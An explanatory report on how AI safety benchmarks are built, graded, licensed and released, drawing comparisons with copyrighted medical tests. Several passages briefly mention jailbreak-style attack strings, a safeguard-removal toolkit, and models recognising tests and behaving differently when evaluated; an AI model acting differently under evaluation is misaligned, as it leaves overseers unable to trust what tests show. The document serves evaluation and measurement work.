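# Public-domain and proprietary metrics for measuring AI safety

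## What is a safety metric, and which parts of it can be open?

A safety metric is a rule that turns the observed behaviour of an AI system into a number. The commonest kind is a share: an evaluator puts a few hundred harmful requests to a chatbot, counts the answers that give real help, and divides. A benchmark is a fixed set of such requests, known as test items, together with a scoring method, so that different systems face the same test. Developers report benchmark scores for their own models, and outside evaluators run tests of their own. The people who read the scores include business managers and procurement staff, according to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

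Computer scientists built benchmarks to compare speed and skill, but a safety benchmark also requires someone to decide what counts as harm before testing begins, which is a value judgement. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5 and GPT-2. GPT-5 knows more and writes better, yet it may rank as less safe because, unlike GPT-2, it could help someone design a weapon.

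Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions. They also warn against reading such a proportion as a probability of harm. A model that fails on 4% of deliberately nasty prompts may give real users harmful answers more or less often than that, depending on what they ask.

### From a construct to a published score

Evaluations follow much the same steps everywhere. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, sets out these steps in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from defining the test's purpose to storing the logs. The guidance mostly covers capability tests and leaves out adversarial testing, but a safety benchmark follows the same steps. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, is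 an older example that is easy to follow because nearly all of it is public. It tested 24 models that were prominent in 2024.

The first step is to name the construct, the property that the test is meant to measure, such as resistance to misuse. HELM Safety covers six kinds of risk: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. A score has construct validity to the extent that it reflects its construct. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, describes a series of steps in which a phenomenon is turned into a task, a metric scores the task, and the score supports a claim about the phenomenon. Any of these steps can fail. For example, Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, point to claims about "mathematical reasoning" that rest on accuracy at answering maths problems.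 In safety testing, the weakest step is usually inferring an answer's consequences from its wording. Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm.

The next part of a metric is its items. Kaiyom and colleagues took theirs from five existing benchmarks, which range in size from 100 plainly unsafe prompts to 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias. One of the five includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a stuck computer process, so that a model cannot earn a perfect score by refusing everything.

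The evaluator then collects the model's answers, which depend on the test settings. The International Network asks evaluators to record whether the developer's safeguards were on, which company hosted the model, and how much randomness the settings allowed (answers can vary even with randomness set to zero). The form of the prompt also affects scores. When Kaiyom and colleagues gave nine models a version of one benchmark with machine-generated attack strings in the prompts, scores fell by 25.9% on average.

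A grader decides whether each answer passes. The grader may be a person, a simple program or another language model. HELM Safety used a program for the multiple-choice questions and averaged the verdicts of two language models for everything else. Those two were chosen partly because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the safest model in the ranking, often declined to grade harmful text. On one especially bad batch of answers, it returned a usable verdict only 72.8% of the time. The International Network advises checking any such grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

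After grading, the evaluator aggregates thousands of verdicts into one figure. HELM Safety takes the mean of five benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives the 100-prompt benchmark the same weight as the one with 58,492 questions. An evaluator worried about rare disasters might report the worst result instead. Some benchmarks then apply thresholds to separate pass from fail or one letter grade from another. HELM Safety has none, and Kaiyom and colleagues state that their results cannot certify any model as safe. Finally, the evaluator publishes the results, which can range from a single leaderboard rank to every prompt and answer behind it.

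### The parts that can be opened or closed

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, distinguish a benchmark's content from its design. The content includes the test items, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches, and the method for combining results into a score. The design is the statement of what the test measures, with the evidence that its scores do measure it. A benchmark's owner can publish either part without the other.

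The division between content and design is not clean. Truong and colleagues place the decision rule under content in their definitions, but later list scoring criteria among the things a transparent design should disclose. The grader could therefore fall under either. Because much depends on the grader, the table below gives it its own row, along with the code and the results.

| Layer | If open | If closed |
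|---|---|---|
| Design | Outsiders can dispute the definition of harm and the evidence for it | Outsiders cannot tell what the number means |
| Items | Anyone can find faulty prompts, and developers can train on them | Training on them is harder, and outsiders cannot check them |
| Grader | Outsiders can measure how often it errs | Outsiders take its verdicts on trust |
| Code | Others can repeat the run with the same settings | A change of settings can move the score unnoticed |
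| Results | Readers can examine single answers | Readers have a summary figure at most |

Existing benchmarks cover most combinations of open and closed content and design. Truong and colleagues place Stanford's HELM project, which includes HELM Safety, as open in both. SEAL, a set of leaderboards from the data-annotation company Scale AI, keeps its test sets private and publishes only broad task categories and a general account of its method. NIST's long-running test of face recognition keeps its images secret but publishes its protocols and detailed error reports. This is close to the combination Truong and colleagues favour, which is closed content with an open design.

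A benchmark can also publish its data but withhold the rules behind its labels. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) released a Chinese safety benchmark with 37,660 records, each containing a prompt, a model's answer, a reference label (safe, unsafe or disputed) and the verdicts of seven automated graders. They withheld the detailed internal safety policy they used to write the prompts, and the instructions for the models that helped produce the reference labels. Outsiders can therefore recompute the published rates, but they can't check whether a label follows from the policy, or add new items and label them in the same way.

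Owners keep test items private mainly because they fear contamination, which occurs when the items, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. Truong and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved all ten of a set of older problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, but none of ten recent ones. A contaminated safety benchmark has the same defect, since a model may have learned to refuse those particular prompts and little else. The standard defence is a hidden set, a group of test items that the owner withholds from developers and the public. This protection is incomplete because testing a commercial model requires the evaluator to send the prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer can store them.

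Hiding the items also does little about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The International Network warns that behaviour may shift when something in the prompt suggests a test, and keeping a prompt secret does not make it look less artificial. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its answer, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that the model was unaware.

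### Seeing, reusing and changing

"Open" is also ambiguous because it can refer to who can see the test, who may reuse it, or who decides how it changes.

Being able to see a metric does not give anyone legal permission to reuse it. A set of prompts on a public web page is normally still under copyright, so a company that copies it into a product needs a licence unless the work is free of copyright. Permission to copy a metric also gives no control over how the original is maintained, such as which faulty items to drop, when to replace an ageing grader, and which version is official. Anyone with the right permission could swap a benchmark's grader and publish new scores, but those scores would no longer be comparable with the originals, and most readers would keep consulting the original leaderboard.

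A new NIST programme is open in some of these three ways but not in others. NIST (2026) describes its AI Technology Evaluation as a closed testing environment with data that developers have not seen. Its first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and video rather than safety, but the arrangement would work equally well for a safety test. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency treats the data as controlled government information, posts the results publicly, and admits anyone who accepts its evaluation plan and participation agreement. So the public can read the plan and the scores, but cannot see or reuse the test data or vote on the rules.

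Who holds that control depends on the kind of owner, and there are five kinds to keep apart:

- Academic groups, such as the Stanford team behind HELM, which updates its benchmarks continuously with suggestions from the research community.
- Government bodies such as NIST, which run periodic tests under central expert oversight and have no product to sell.
- Companies. Scale AI decides what goes into SEAL, and it also supplies training data to developers, a double role that Truong and colleagues count against it.
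- Industry groups, such as MLCommons, which publishes a safety benchmark called AILuminate.
- Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which adopt specifications through a formal procedure.

Whether a company or a university owns a metric does not determine how much of it is open, since a company can give away everything it writes and a university can keep a test set hidden.

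### What a reader loses with a closed grader

The grader probably gets the least attention of the five layers, but it deserves more. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 500 harmful prompts and the grader marks 20 answers as unsafe. The unsafe rate is 20/500, or 4%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express the sampling error of a proportion, runs from about 2.6% to 6.1%. That range accounts for chance in which prompts were drawn, but not for any mistakes the grader made.

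Now suppose that a comparison with human labels shows two kinds of error. The grader misses 20% of the unsafe answers, so its sensitivity (the share of unsafe answers that it catches) is 0.80. It also wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, so its specificity (the share of safe answers that it passes) is 0.98. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

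corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.78, or about 2.6%, which matches the lower end of the Wilson interval only by coincidence. This means about 13 of the 500 answers were unsafe. The grader flagged ten of those and ten of the 487 safe answers, so half of its 20 flags were false alarms.

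A false-alarm rate of only 2% distorts the result this much because safe answers far outnumber unsafe ones, as they usually do. Yang and colleagues found unsafe rates between 0.93% and 3.35% across four models on their 538 plain prompts. This imbalance also makes the corrected figure sensitive to small changes in the false-alarm rate. It would be 3.8% if the grader wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, and 1.3% if it wrongly flagged 3%.

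The two error rates have to come from a calibration set, a sample of answers labelled by both people and the grader. The sample has to resemble the test, because error rates from one test cannot be used for another. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that take audio input, had annotators label 500 answers without seeing the grader's labels. The grader missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, or 13.7%. With that rate, the formula in the example returns a negative number, because such a grader would flag about 68 answers even if all 500 were safe.

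A grader's error rates may vary even within a single test. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model graders recognise explicit harm such as violence much better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased when the calibration answers contain a different mix of good and bad from the test, but only if the two error rates stay the same. If the rates differ, the correction can mislead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that a weak grader makes this worse, because it shrinks the denominator of the formula and so magnifies any mismatch in the rates.

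A reader who has only the 4% cannot make this correction. It requires the grader, its error rates on comparable answers, or the individual answers and verdicts, so that people can relabel a sample. The release by Yang and colleagues allows such a check for all seven of their graders. On the altered, deliberately evasive prompts, no grader had both the fewest misses and the fewest false flags. If an owner publishes the prompts but nothing about the grading, the reader cannot tell whether the rate is 4% or 2.6%. The owner could publish the grader's error rates even while keeping the prompts private.

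## What does it mean to put a metric in the public domain?

A work is in the public domain when nobody holds copyright in it, so anyone may copy, change or sell it without asking. This happens when the copyright expires, the law never granted one, or the owner gives it up. Newman and Feldman (2011), in *Copyright and Open Access at the Bedside*, explain that US copyright begins automatically when someone writes a work down and lasts until 70 years after the author's death, or for up to 120 years if an employer commissioned the work. The owner of a set of test prompts must therefore give up the copyright deliberately to release them into the public domain, because failing to claim it is not enough.

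Putting a metric in the public domain releases only the rights its owner held, which are fewer than many people assume.

### What the law lets anyone own

U.S. copyright covers the wording of a work but not the method it describes. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes ideas, procedures, processes and systems, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Circular 31* lists formulas and algorithms among the things copyright does not protect. The rule goes back to *Baker v. Selden* (1880), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that copyright in a book explaining a bookkeeping system gave no monopoly over the system.

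Nobody owns the rule "divide the unsafe answers by all the answers" or the correction for a grader's errors. Anyone may write 500 new prompts about the same hazards and compute the share of unsafe answers. But the exact text of the original prompts, the instructions to a grader model, and the code belong to whoever wrote them. Prompts that a language model wrote alone may be an exception, since US copyright requires a human author.

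Scoring keys and thresholds fall somewhere between a formula and a text. The Eighth Circuit's *Applied Innovations Inc v. Regents of the University of Minnesota* (1989) shows how a court may treat them. Applied Innovations sold software that scored the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a psychological test of 550 short statements, such as "I am a good mixer", that people mark as true or false. One version of the software contained 38 of the statements, and another contained none.

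The university won against both versions. The judges found that the statements, though short, were original enough for copyright. They called the scoring data "a close question" but sided with the university because the test's creators had used clinical experience to adjust the output of their formulas. The company had to pay about $389,000 in damages. By the same reasoning, a table of harm weights that experts tuned by hand might be protected, while weights taken directly from a published formula probably would not be.

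This is not settled law. IP Mall's *56 Exams©* points out that in 1991 the Supreme Court rejected effort alone as a basis for copyright, which weakens some older rulings in favour of test owners. Feldman and Newman (2013), in *Copyright at the Bedside*, go further and argue that a medical test is a process even when it consists only of words, so copyright should not cover it at all. They acknowledge in the abstract of the longer, law-review version that the precedents are unclear and the courts divided. Neither a benchmark's owner nor someone who wants to copy the benchmark can rely on their view.

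Under section 105 of the Copyright Act, works that US federal employees write as part of their jobs have no US copyright. A test written by NIST staff is therefore in the public domain in the United States, although other countries may still protect it. The public may not be able to see all of it, because NIST keeps some test data hidden. Contractors and grant holders can own the copyright in what they write. In the MMPI case, the university had accepted $7,462 from a federal relief agency whose rules restricted copyright in the results. The Eighth Circuit held that this restriction did not bind the university, because the agency had never published it in the Federal Register and nobody had proved that the researchers knew of it. A funder who wants a test to be free to use should write that into the grant.

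A 1996 European Union directive created a database right separate from copyright. Makers who invest substantially in collecting, checking or presenting data can, for 15 years, forbid others to extract a substantial part of the database, even if no single entry is copyrighted. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that money spent on creating the data does not count, so a European team that gathers and verifies thousands of existing prompts has a better claim than one that invents its own. The United States has no such right, and American makers generally cannot claim the European one.

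The Copyright Alliance's *What Is Not Protected by Copyright Law?* explains that copyright does not cover titles, slogans or short phrases, so an owner who wants to control a benchmark's name has to use trademark law.

Contracts can restrict what copyright leaves free, but they bind only those who agree to them. Feldman and Newman describe terms from the test publisher Psychological Assessment Resources (PAR) that forbid buyers to reveal the questions or even to tell patients their results. Software companies have used similar terms to restrict performance tests. Oracle's database licences, for example, have long barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its consent. In AI testing, the restrictive contract may well come from the model's developer rather than the test's owner. If a developer's terms of service forbid attempts to get round its safeguards, those terms still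 bind a tester who uses a free set of attack prompts.

### What each licence allows

The owner of a metric can release it under one of several standard legal texts. CC0, from Creative Commons, comes closest to a true public-domain dedication. The owner gives up copyright and database rights worldwide as far as local law permits, and grants an unconditional licence where it does not. Under CC BY, the owner keeps the copyright but allows any use, including commercial use, by anyone who gives credit and notes any changes. Apache 2.0 and MIT are software licences with similar effects. Both require users to keep the legal notices, and Apache 2.0 also includes a patent licence from the contributors. Non-commercial licences such as CC BY-NC do not permit commercial use.

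| Terms | A rival test-maker | A regulator | A developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | May alter, rename and sell the test without credit | May reprint it in rules or guidance | May run it, change it and build it into products |
| CC BY | May do the same with credit and a note of changes | May reprint it with credit | May do the same, with credit when it shares the test |
| Apache 2.0 or MIT | May sell a changed version that keeps the notices | May reprint it with the notices | May put it into closed software that keeps the notices |
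| Non-commercial | May adapt it but not sell it | Can probably run it, but the firms it oversees may need permission | Needs permission, or a lawyer's opinion, to test a commercial product |
| No licence | May copy the method but not the wording | Needs permission or a legal exception | Needs permission or a legal exception |

CC0, CC BY, Apache 2.0 and MIT differ little for a developer who only wants to run a test in private. The difference matters more to someone who merges material from dozens of benchmarks and has to keep every credit and notice. CC0 removes that requirement, but it also makes crediting the people who wrote the items voluntary.

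*Benefits and harms of copyright restrictions and conditions on burnout* (Badgett, Xirasagar and Okut, 2026) recommends a version of the non-commercial option for medical questionnaires, in which researchers would use and adapt the questionnaire for free and companies would pay for a separate licence. This seems a poor fit for an AI safety test, because companies make the products that most need testing. A fee or legal uncertainty would discourage them from using the test, though its developers presumably want them to use it.

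If a metric has no licence, the user bears the legal risk. Newman and Feldman put US damages at up to $30,000 per work even for someone who infringed by accident, and up to $150,000 for wilful infringement. They call the fair use exception "narrower than it sounds". A university may accept that risk to use a set of 100 prompts, but a company's lawyers might not.

Some safety benchmarks have clearer licence terms than others. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* catalogues 270 benchmarks, along with AI systems' individual answers to them. Its entry for HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, gives the licence as Apache-2.0 (Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*). Its entry for SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence, lists the licence as "unknown" (Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*). The test's creators may have stated a licence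 somewhere the cataloguers did not look. Anyone can read the prompts, and the Stanford team behind HELM Safety has run the test on 81 models, but a user who relies on the catalogue can't tell what is allowed.

### A test that became proprietary

Medicine has a longer record of what happens when owners restrict or release a test. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), published in 1975, is a short check for dementia that covers memory, arithmetic, language and awareness of time and place. According to Newman and Feldman, it spread for three decades through textbooks, pocket guides and websites, and many medical students memorized it. It became the standard test without any formal release and was under copyright the whole time.

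In 2000 the authors began to enforce their rights by transferring the copyright to a company that two of them had founded. In 2001 that company gave PAR an exclusive worldwide licence. By 2011 PAR was charging $1.23 per test, and the form was gradually disappearing from textbooks and websites. Newman and Feldman thought that many doctors either did not know of the restrictions or ignored them.

The dispute then spread to the Sweet 16, a competing 16-item test developed by Tamara Fong of Harvard and meant to be free. Like the MMSE, it asked patients where they were and what day it was, and had them recall three objects. In March 2011 her team took it off the internet at PAR's request. By January 2012, doctors could no longer use it in clinical care, a spokeswoman for Fong's medical centre told American Medical News (2012). Newman said the tests were alike because such tools rest on the same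 research, according to an account from UCSF (2011). No court ruled on whether the Sweet 16 infringed anything. The threat of a lawsuit was apparently enough to end its clinical use, even though the law lets anyone use the underlying method.

Enforcement has continued since then. Moret-Tatay, Iborra-Marmolejo and colleagues (2024) had to state in *Correction* that they had used an unauthorised Spanish version of the MMSE, for which PAR later gave permission. In the Canadian province of Alberta, the public health service removed all MMSE forms from its record systems after its copyright contract expired in August 2022. Alberta Health Services' *Cognitive Screening Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) lists the six replacements a working group chose and the permissions obtained for them. The switch was harder because the insurer Alberta Blue Cross's rules for authorising medication referred to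 the MMSE by name, so the insurer had to agree to accept two of the replacements instead.

In a review of 149 studies, summarised by 2 Minute Medicine, most of the alternative tests performed about as well as the MMSE. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) reports that many practitioners moved to the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) once the MMSE cost money. Another reason for the move was that the MoCA is better at detecting early decline, as *Converting from the Montreal Cognitive Assessment to the Mini-Mental State Examination-2* notes. The same article says that, as a result of the move, clinical trials now use different scales, so their results are hard to compare.

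The MoCA did not stay free either. Tanveer, Croucher and Porter (2022), in *Cultural modification of neuropsychiatric assessment*, report that its owner began to assert rights in 2019, requiring users to get paid accreditation and renew it every two years. They judged that this put the test out of reach of public health services in most poorer countries. The owner later dropped the charge for publicly operated organisations, including Alberta's health service. So the doctors who switched from the MMSE to the free MoCA had no lasting right to use it, which an irrevocable licence would have given them.

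### A test that its owner released

The PHQ-9 is a nine-question form that patients fill in to measure depression. The drug company Pfizer supported its development, and a form from Pfizer's *Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* (2005) carries the notice "All rights reserved". Pharmafile's *Digital Pharma* (2010) gives July 2010 as the date when the company put the questionnaire online for anyone to download for free.

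According to the University of Salford's *Patient Health Questionnaire* page, Pfizer still holds the copyright to the PHQ-9, but nobody needs permission to reproduce, translate, display or distribute it. The form is often described as being in the public domain, for example by Newman and Feldman and in CamCOPS's *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)*, a page of documentation for clinical software. This is less exact, because a standing permission is not a dedication to the public domain. The permission does not mention rewording or shortening the questions, and an informal permission may be easier to withdraw than CC0 or a Creative Commons licence, which are both designed to be irrevocable.

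Most of the questionnaire's success came before the release. When Pfizer announced the release, it said that the US Veterans Administration, the Department of Defense and Britain's National Health Service had already adopted the PHQ-9 as a standard measure. It also counted more than 560 publications on the PHQ and a related anxiety questionnaire between 1999 and 2009. Permission from a cooperative owner had evidently been enough for large institutions to use the questionnaire.

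Badgett and colleagues tried to measure the effect of restrictions. For each of six scales, they counted the papers each year that named the scale in the title or abstract, then divided by the number of papers on the scale's original subject, such as dementia for the MMSE. In the most recent trends, this share was falling for the two restricted scales, the MMSE and a burnout questionnaire, and rising for the four free ones, including the PHQ-9. The difference in trend was statistically significant in six of the eight pairings of a restricted scale with a free one.

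The result for the MMSE is weaker than this summary suggests. Its slope was −0.047 a year, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to 0.045, so the data are compatible with no decline. The fairest comparison is with the Saint Louis University Mental Status exam (SLUMS), a free test that does the same job, and that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.278). The PHQ-9, which rose steeply at 2.409 a year, comes from a different field of medicine. The study also counts citations rather than patients tested, and with six hand-picked scales it can't separate the effect of copyright from that of age or quality. It is fair evidence that free scales can keep gaining citations for decades, but it doesn't reliably show how much charging a fee reduces a scale's use.

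### How far the comparison carries

Clinical scales and safety benchmarks are both mostly words, and both gain value when everyone uses the same one. The MMSE shows that a test can become a standard while its legal status stays vague, and that the bill may arrive 25 years later. It also shows how an owner's claim can frighten off a competitor that copied only the general approach. Both things could happen to a safety benchmark with no stated licence, particularly if a regulator or a large buyer began to require it by name. (Formal standards bodies, which charge for many of their documents, raise a similar problem.)

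The comparison fails on secrecy. PAR argued that its tests would stop being valid if the public could see them. Feldman and Newman replied that a patient who can memorise the answers to a dementia test probably doesn't have dementia. But a safety test does lose its value through contamination. The MMPI is a closer match. When the University of Minnesota sued a New Zealand website for posting that test, its lawyer argued that the validity of answers is doubtful once people have seen the questions (MPR News, *Why the U is suing a New Zealand Web site*, 2012). An owner of safety prompts can make the same argument in good faith.

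A fee of $1.23 per patient adds up for a rural clinic, but a comparable fee would be negligible for a company that spends billions on computing. AI developers therefore have more reason to worry about conditions on use, such as a ban on publishing results, than about price, which matters more to small academic groups. Safety benchmarks also become outdated much faster than the MMSE did, so an owner who waited 25 years to enforce rights in one would probably find that nobody still used it.

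*Corrigendum and Editorial Warning Regarding Use of the MMAS Scale* describes how the owners of a questionnaire about whether patients take their medicine have searched the literature for studies that used it, then asked the researchers to buy licences after the fact, at prices that could reach tens of thousands of dollars. The journal that published this warning now discourages researchers from using any instrument without a Creative Commons Attribution licence. AI journals and conferences could adopt the same policy for benchmarks with little effort.

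### What a dedication cannot do

Giving up copyright does not stop anyone from changing a test and keeping its name. HarmBench already exists in two forms. The original applies 16 attack methods to each harmful request and uses its own grader, a modified Llama 2 model. The HELM Safety leaderboard uses the plain requests and a different grader. A model that refuses a plain request may comply when the request is disguised, so a good "HarmBench score" from HELM is little indication of how the model would do on the original test. Stanford AIMS Lab states the difference openly, and the Apache licence permits such changes. Still, a reader who sees only the name and the number could mistake one test for the other.

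A trademark gives the owner of a metric some control over how others use its name, because CC0, CC BY and Apache 2.0 all leave trademark rights with the owner. The owner could let anyone alter the items but reserve the name for runs that follow the published procedure. Few academic groups have the budget to register a trademark, monitor its use and pay lawyers when people misuse it. A cheaper option is to number every version and ask users to report the version number with the score.

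Putting a metric in the public domain doesn't fund its upkeep. The Stanford catalogue marks both HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests as saturated, which usually means that too many models score near the top for the test to separate them well. Anyone may write harder items for HarmBench, but no one is required to. The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, had a wealthy sponsor in Pfizer, whose website offered instructions and versions in nearly 80 languages. A benchmark that three doctoral students released under CC0 has no such support once they graduate.

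Newman and Feldman also objected that the public domain doesn't guarantee that later improvements will be free. A company could fix the faulty items in a CC0 benchmark and sell the improved version under restrictive terms. They preferred copyleft licences, which let anyone use and change a work as long as they release their own version on the same terms. The Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence is one example. For a safety benchmark, copyleft would keep published corrections open to everyone, but it might deter a company that wants to mix the items with confidential ones and share the result with customers.

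Owners can waive only their own rights. Many safety benchmarks borrow items from older ones or collect prompts posted online, and a CC0 notice on the collection doesn't remove the original creators' rights. A careful publisher therefore lists each item's source and terms of use. None of these licences can keep the items out of a model's training data, and CC0 permits developers to train on them.

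## Why release safety metrics to everyone, and what speaks against it?

An owner who releases a safety metric gives up any income from it and much of the control over it. Supporters of release argue that a test is a public good, that outsiders can use it to check developers' claims, that a common test makes systems comparable, that people with little money can run it, and that developers lose control over the tests of their own products. Some of these reasons apply only if the owner publishes the test items, while for others publishing the method is enough.

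### Three released tools

Much of the case for release comes from organisations that have released something themselves. In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, published Inspect, software that gives test items to a language model, scores the answers and logs the whole run. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* describes a companion collection, Inspect Evals, with more than 200 ready-made tests.

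Petri tests models through simulated conversations. An auditor model takes a short written scenario, plays the user, and talks to the model under test for up to 30 turns. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on traits such as flattery. The AI company Anthropic released the tool in October 2025. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports a first trial on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now lists more than 170 scenarios and 38 scoring dimensions.

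In July 2025, the research nonprofit FAR.AI released a toolkit that measures how much more dangerous a model becomes when its safeguards are removed. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) multiply a model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. They do this before and after removing the safeguards, and call the difference the safety gap. For example, a model with 70% accuracy might comply with 10% of requests before removal and 90% after. Its score would rise from 0.07 to 0.63, a gap of 0.56. The toolkit is meant for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

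The licence is clearest for Inspect. Its package record, UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), lists UK AISI as the author and gives the permissive MIT licence. Petri now belongs to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit that took over its development from Anthropic in May 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. The Rundown AI, a directory of AI tools, also lists Petri under the MIT licence. FAR.AI still owns its toolkit and calls it open source, but the announcement does not name a licence.

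### A public good that someone has to pay for

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and its owner cannot easily exclude anyone. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a benchmark becomes a public good once people use it as a public standard. Another laboratory can run the test without taking anything from the rest, so a fee only turns away users who would have cost the owner nothing.

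They also argue that private owners will invest too little in good tests. The owner pays for the experts, the checking and the updates, while much of the benefit goes to regulators, buyers and the public. In their model, society does best when the last dollar spent on a test adds one dollar of total value. The owner captures only a fraction α of that value, so it stops sooner, when the last dollar adds one dollar to its own share.

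Suppose that spending an amount I on a test creates a total value of 20√I. The value minus the cost, 20√I − I, is greatest when I is 100. An owner who captures 30% of the value (α = 0.3) maximises 6√I − I instead and spends only 9, which is 9% of the ideal investment. The square root is only an illustration, but any curve with diminishing returns would also lead the owner to spend too little.

Esposito and Zhang list the real size of α as an open question, but they do have pay data from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation work. The pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher on the hardest quarter of tasks than on the easiest quarter. This fits their claim that good test items need scarce and expensive experts, though micro1 would profit if people believed that claim.

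The argument supports public funding better than it supports release. Giving a test away further reduces the owner's share of its value, which worsens the underinvestment unless somebody else pays. Esposito and Zhang call for public money, but they would publish only the procedures and protect the live items, because they expect published items to lose their value as developers train on them. Protecting the items is in tension with the claim that another user costs nothing, because that claim holds only if users have the items, the grader and the code, with permission to use them. An owner who hides the items has to run the test for each new user and pay for the run.

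### Checking and comparing results

A developer's safety claim is easier to believe if outsiders can repeat the test behind it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of the safety policies that AI companies publish, gave Amazon's policy 0% for third-party replication of its safeguard tests because the policy mentioned no such replication. The grade covers only the published policy, so Amazon may allow replication that the policy doesn't mention.

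Dombrowski and colleagues say one purpose of their toolkit is to produce reproducible evidence, and UK AISI describes Inspect as a way to run repeatable tests. Anyone who wants to repeat a result needs the test items, the exact grader, the code, the settings and the same model. The owner of a metric usually can't provide the model. FAR.AI's own study used Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and others can get the same models because Meta has published the weights. But a company that offers its model only through its own servers can change or withdraw it at any time. The tester can then publish the old answers so that others can regrade them, even if nobody can run the test again.

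Comparing AI systems requires measuring them in the same way. UK AISI lists a lack of "shared standards of measurement" among the difficulties evaluators face, and presents Inspect Evals as a first step towards fixing it. Members of the industry group MLCommons went further in an April 2024 essay for IEEE Spectrum, arguing that AI systems will get safer over time if everyone measures them against common safety objectives. As evidence, they pointed to the group's speed benchmarks, on which AI training had become more than 50 times faster since 2018.

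That evidence only weakly supports a claim about safety. Chip makers had strong commercial reasons to build faster hardware anyway, and speed is measured in units everyone agrees on, whereas the essay calls safety "inherently subjective, contextual, and contested". Buyers can still use a common test to see which of two chatbots gave more harmful answers to the same prompts, even if the test makes neither chatbot safer.

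Such a comparison requires testing every system with the same items, grader and settings, but the items don't have to be public. One organisation could run a hidden test on all the models and publish the results. A licence that lets anyone alter the test may even make comparison harder, as the two versions of HarmBench show.

### Testing without money or permission

UK AISI says sharing its tools "lowers the barrier" for other evaluators and suggests that organisations could use them to build their own version of the institute. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) gives trust and wide participation as the reasons for choosing an open-source model.

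Free metrics can save their users a lot of money. According to the MLCommons essay, a good human rating often costs tens of dollars per answer, and a thorough test may have tens of thousands of prompts. At $20 an answer, rating 20,000 answers would cost $400,000. A small charity could write some prompts of its own but could not afford the ratings, so a free automated grader with known error rates may be worth more to it than free prompts.

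Free software can still cost money to run. Meridian Labs warns that a full default run of Petri typically takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend", meaning the fees that AI companies charge for each use of their models. It also warns that these companies may block accounts that make too many harmful requests. A charity can use Petri without asking Meridian Labs, but it can't test a commercial model for long if the developer objects. It can avoid this problem by running open-weight models itself, though the largest ones require expensive hardware.

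In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) doubt that access is worth as much as its supporters claim. They point out that a few elite institutions, mostly Western, create the most influential benchmarks, and that most popular language-model benchmarks test only English. Researchers elsewhere can run these tests but have little say in what counts as a good result. Branford and Kraft also argue that open benchmarks can benefit rich companies most, because small laboratories contribute improvements that everyone can see, while companies that can afford to build products at scale take most of the profit.

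Their argument is mainly philosophical, and they don't show that closed tests would treat small laboratories any better. A licence that permits changes meets part of the complaint, because a health ministry in Kenya could then translate a test into Swahili and replace the American scams in it with local ones. The ministry would need the text of the items and permission to rewrite them. If only the method were published, it would have to write all the items itself.

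### Control over the test

A developer that controls a test of its own product has a reason to make the test easy. Esposito and Zhang argue that this temptation grows with the rewards for a good score and with how easily the developer can influence the test. The developer can make the test easier without falsifying anything, by choosing what to include. For example, if its chatbot refuses questions about bombs but flatters users who are having a mental health crisis, the developer can get a good score by testing only questions about bombs.

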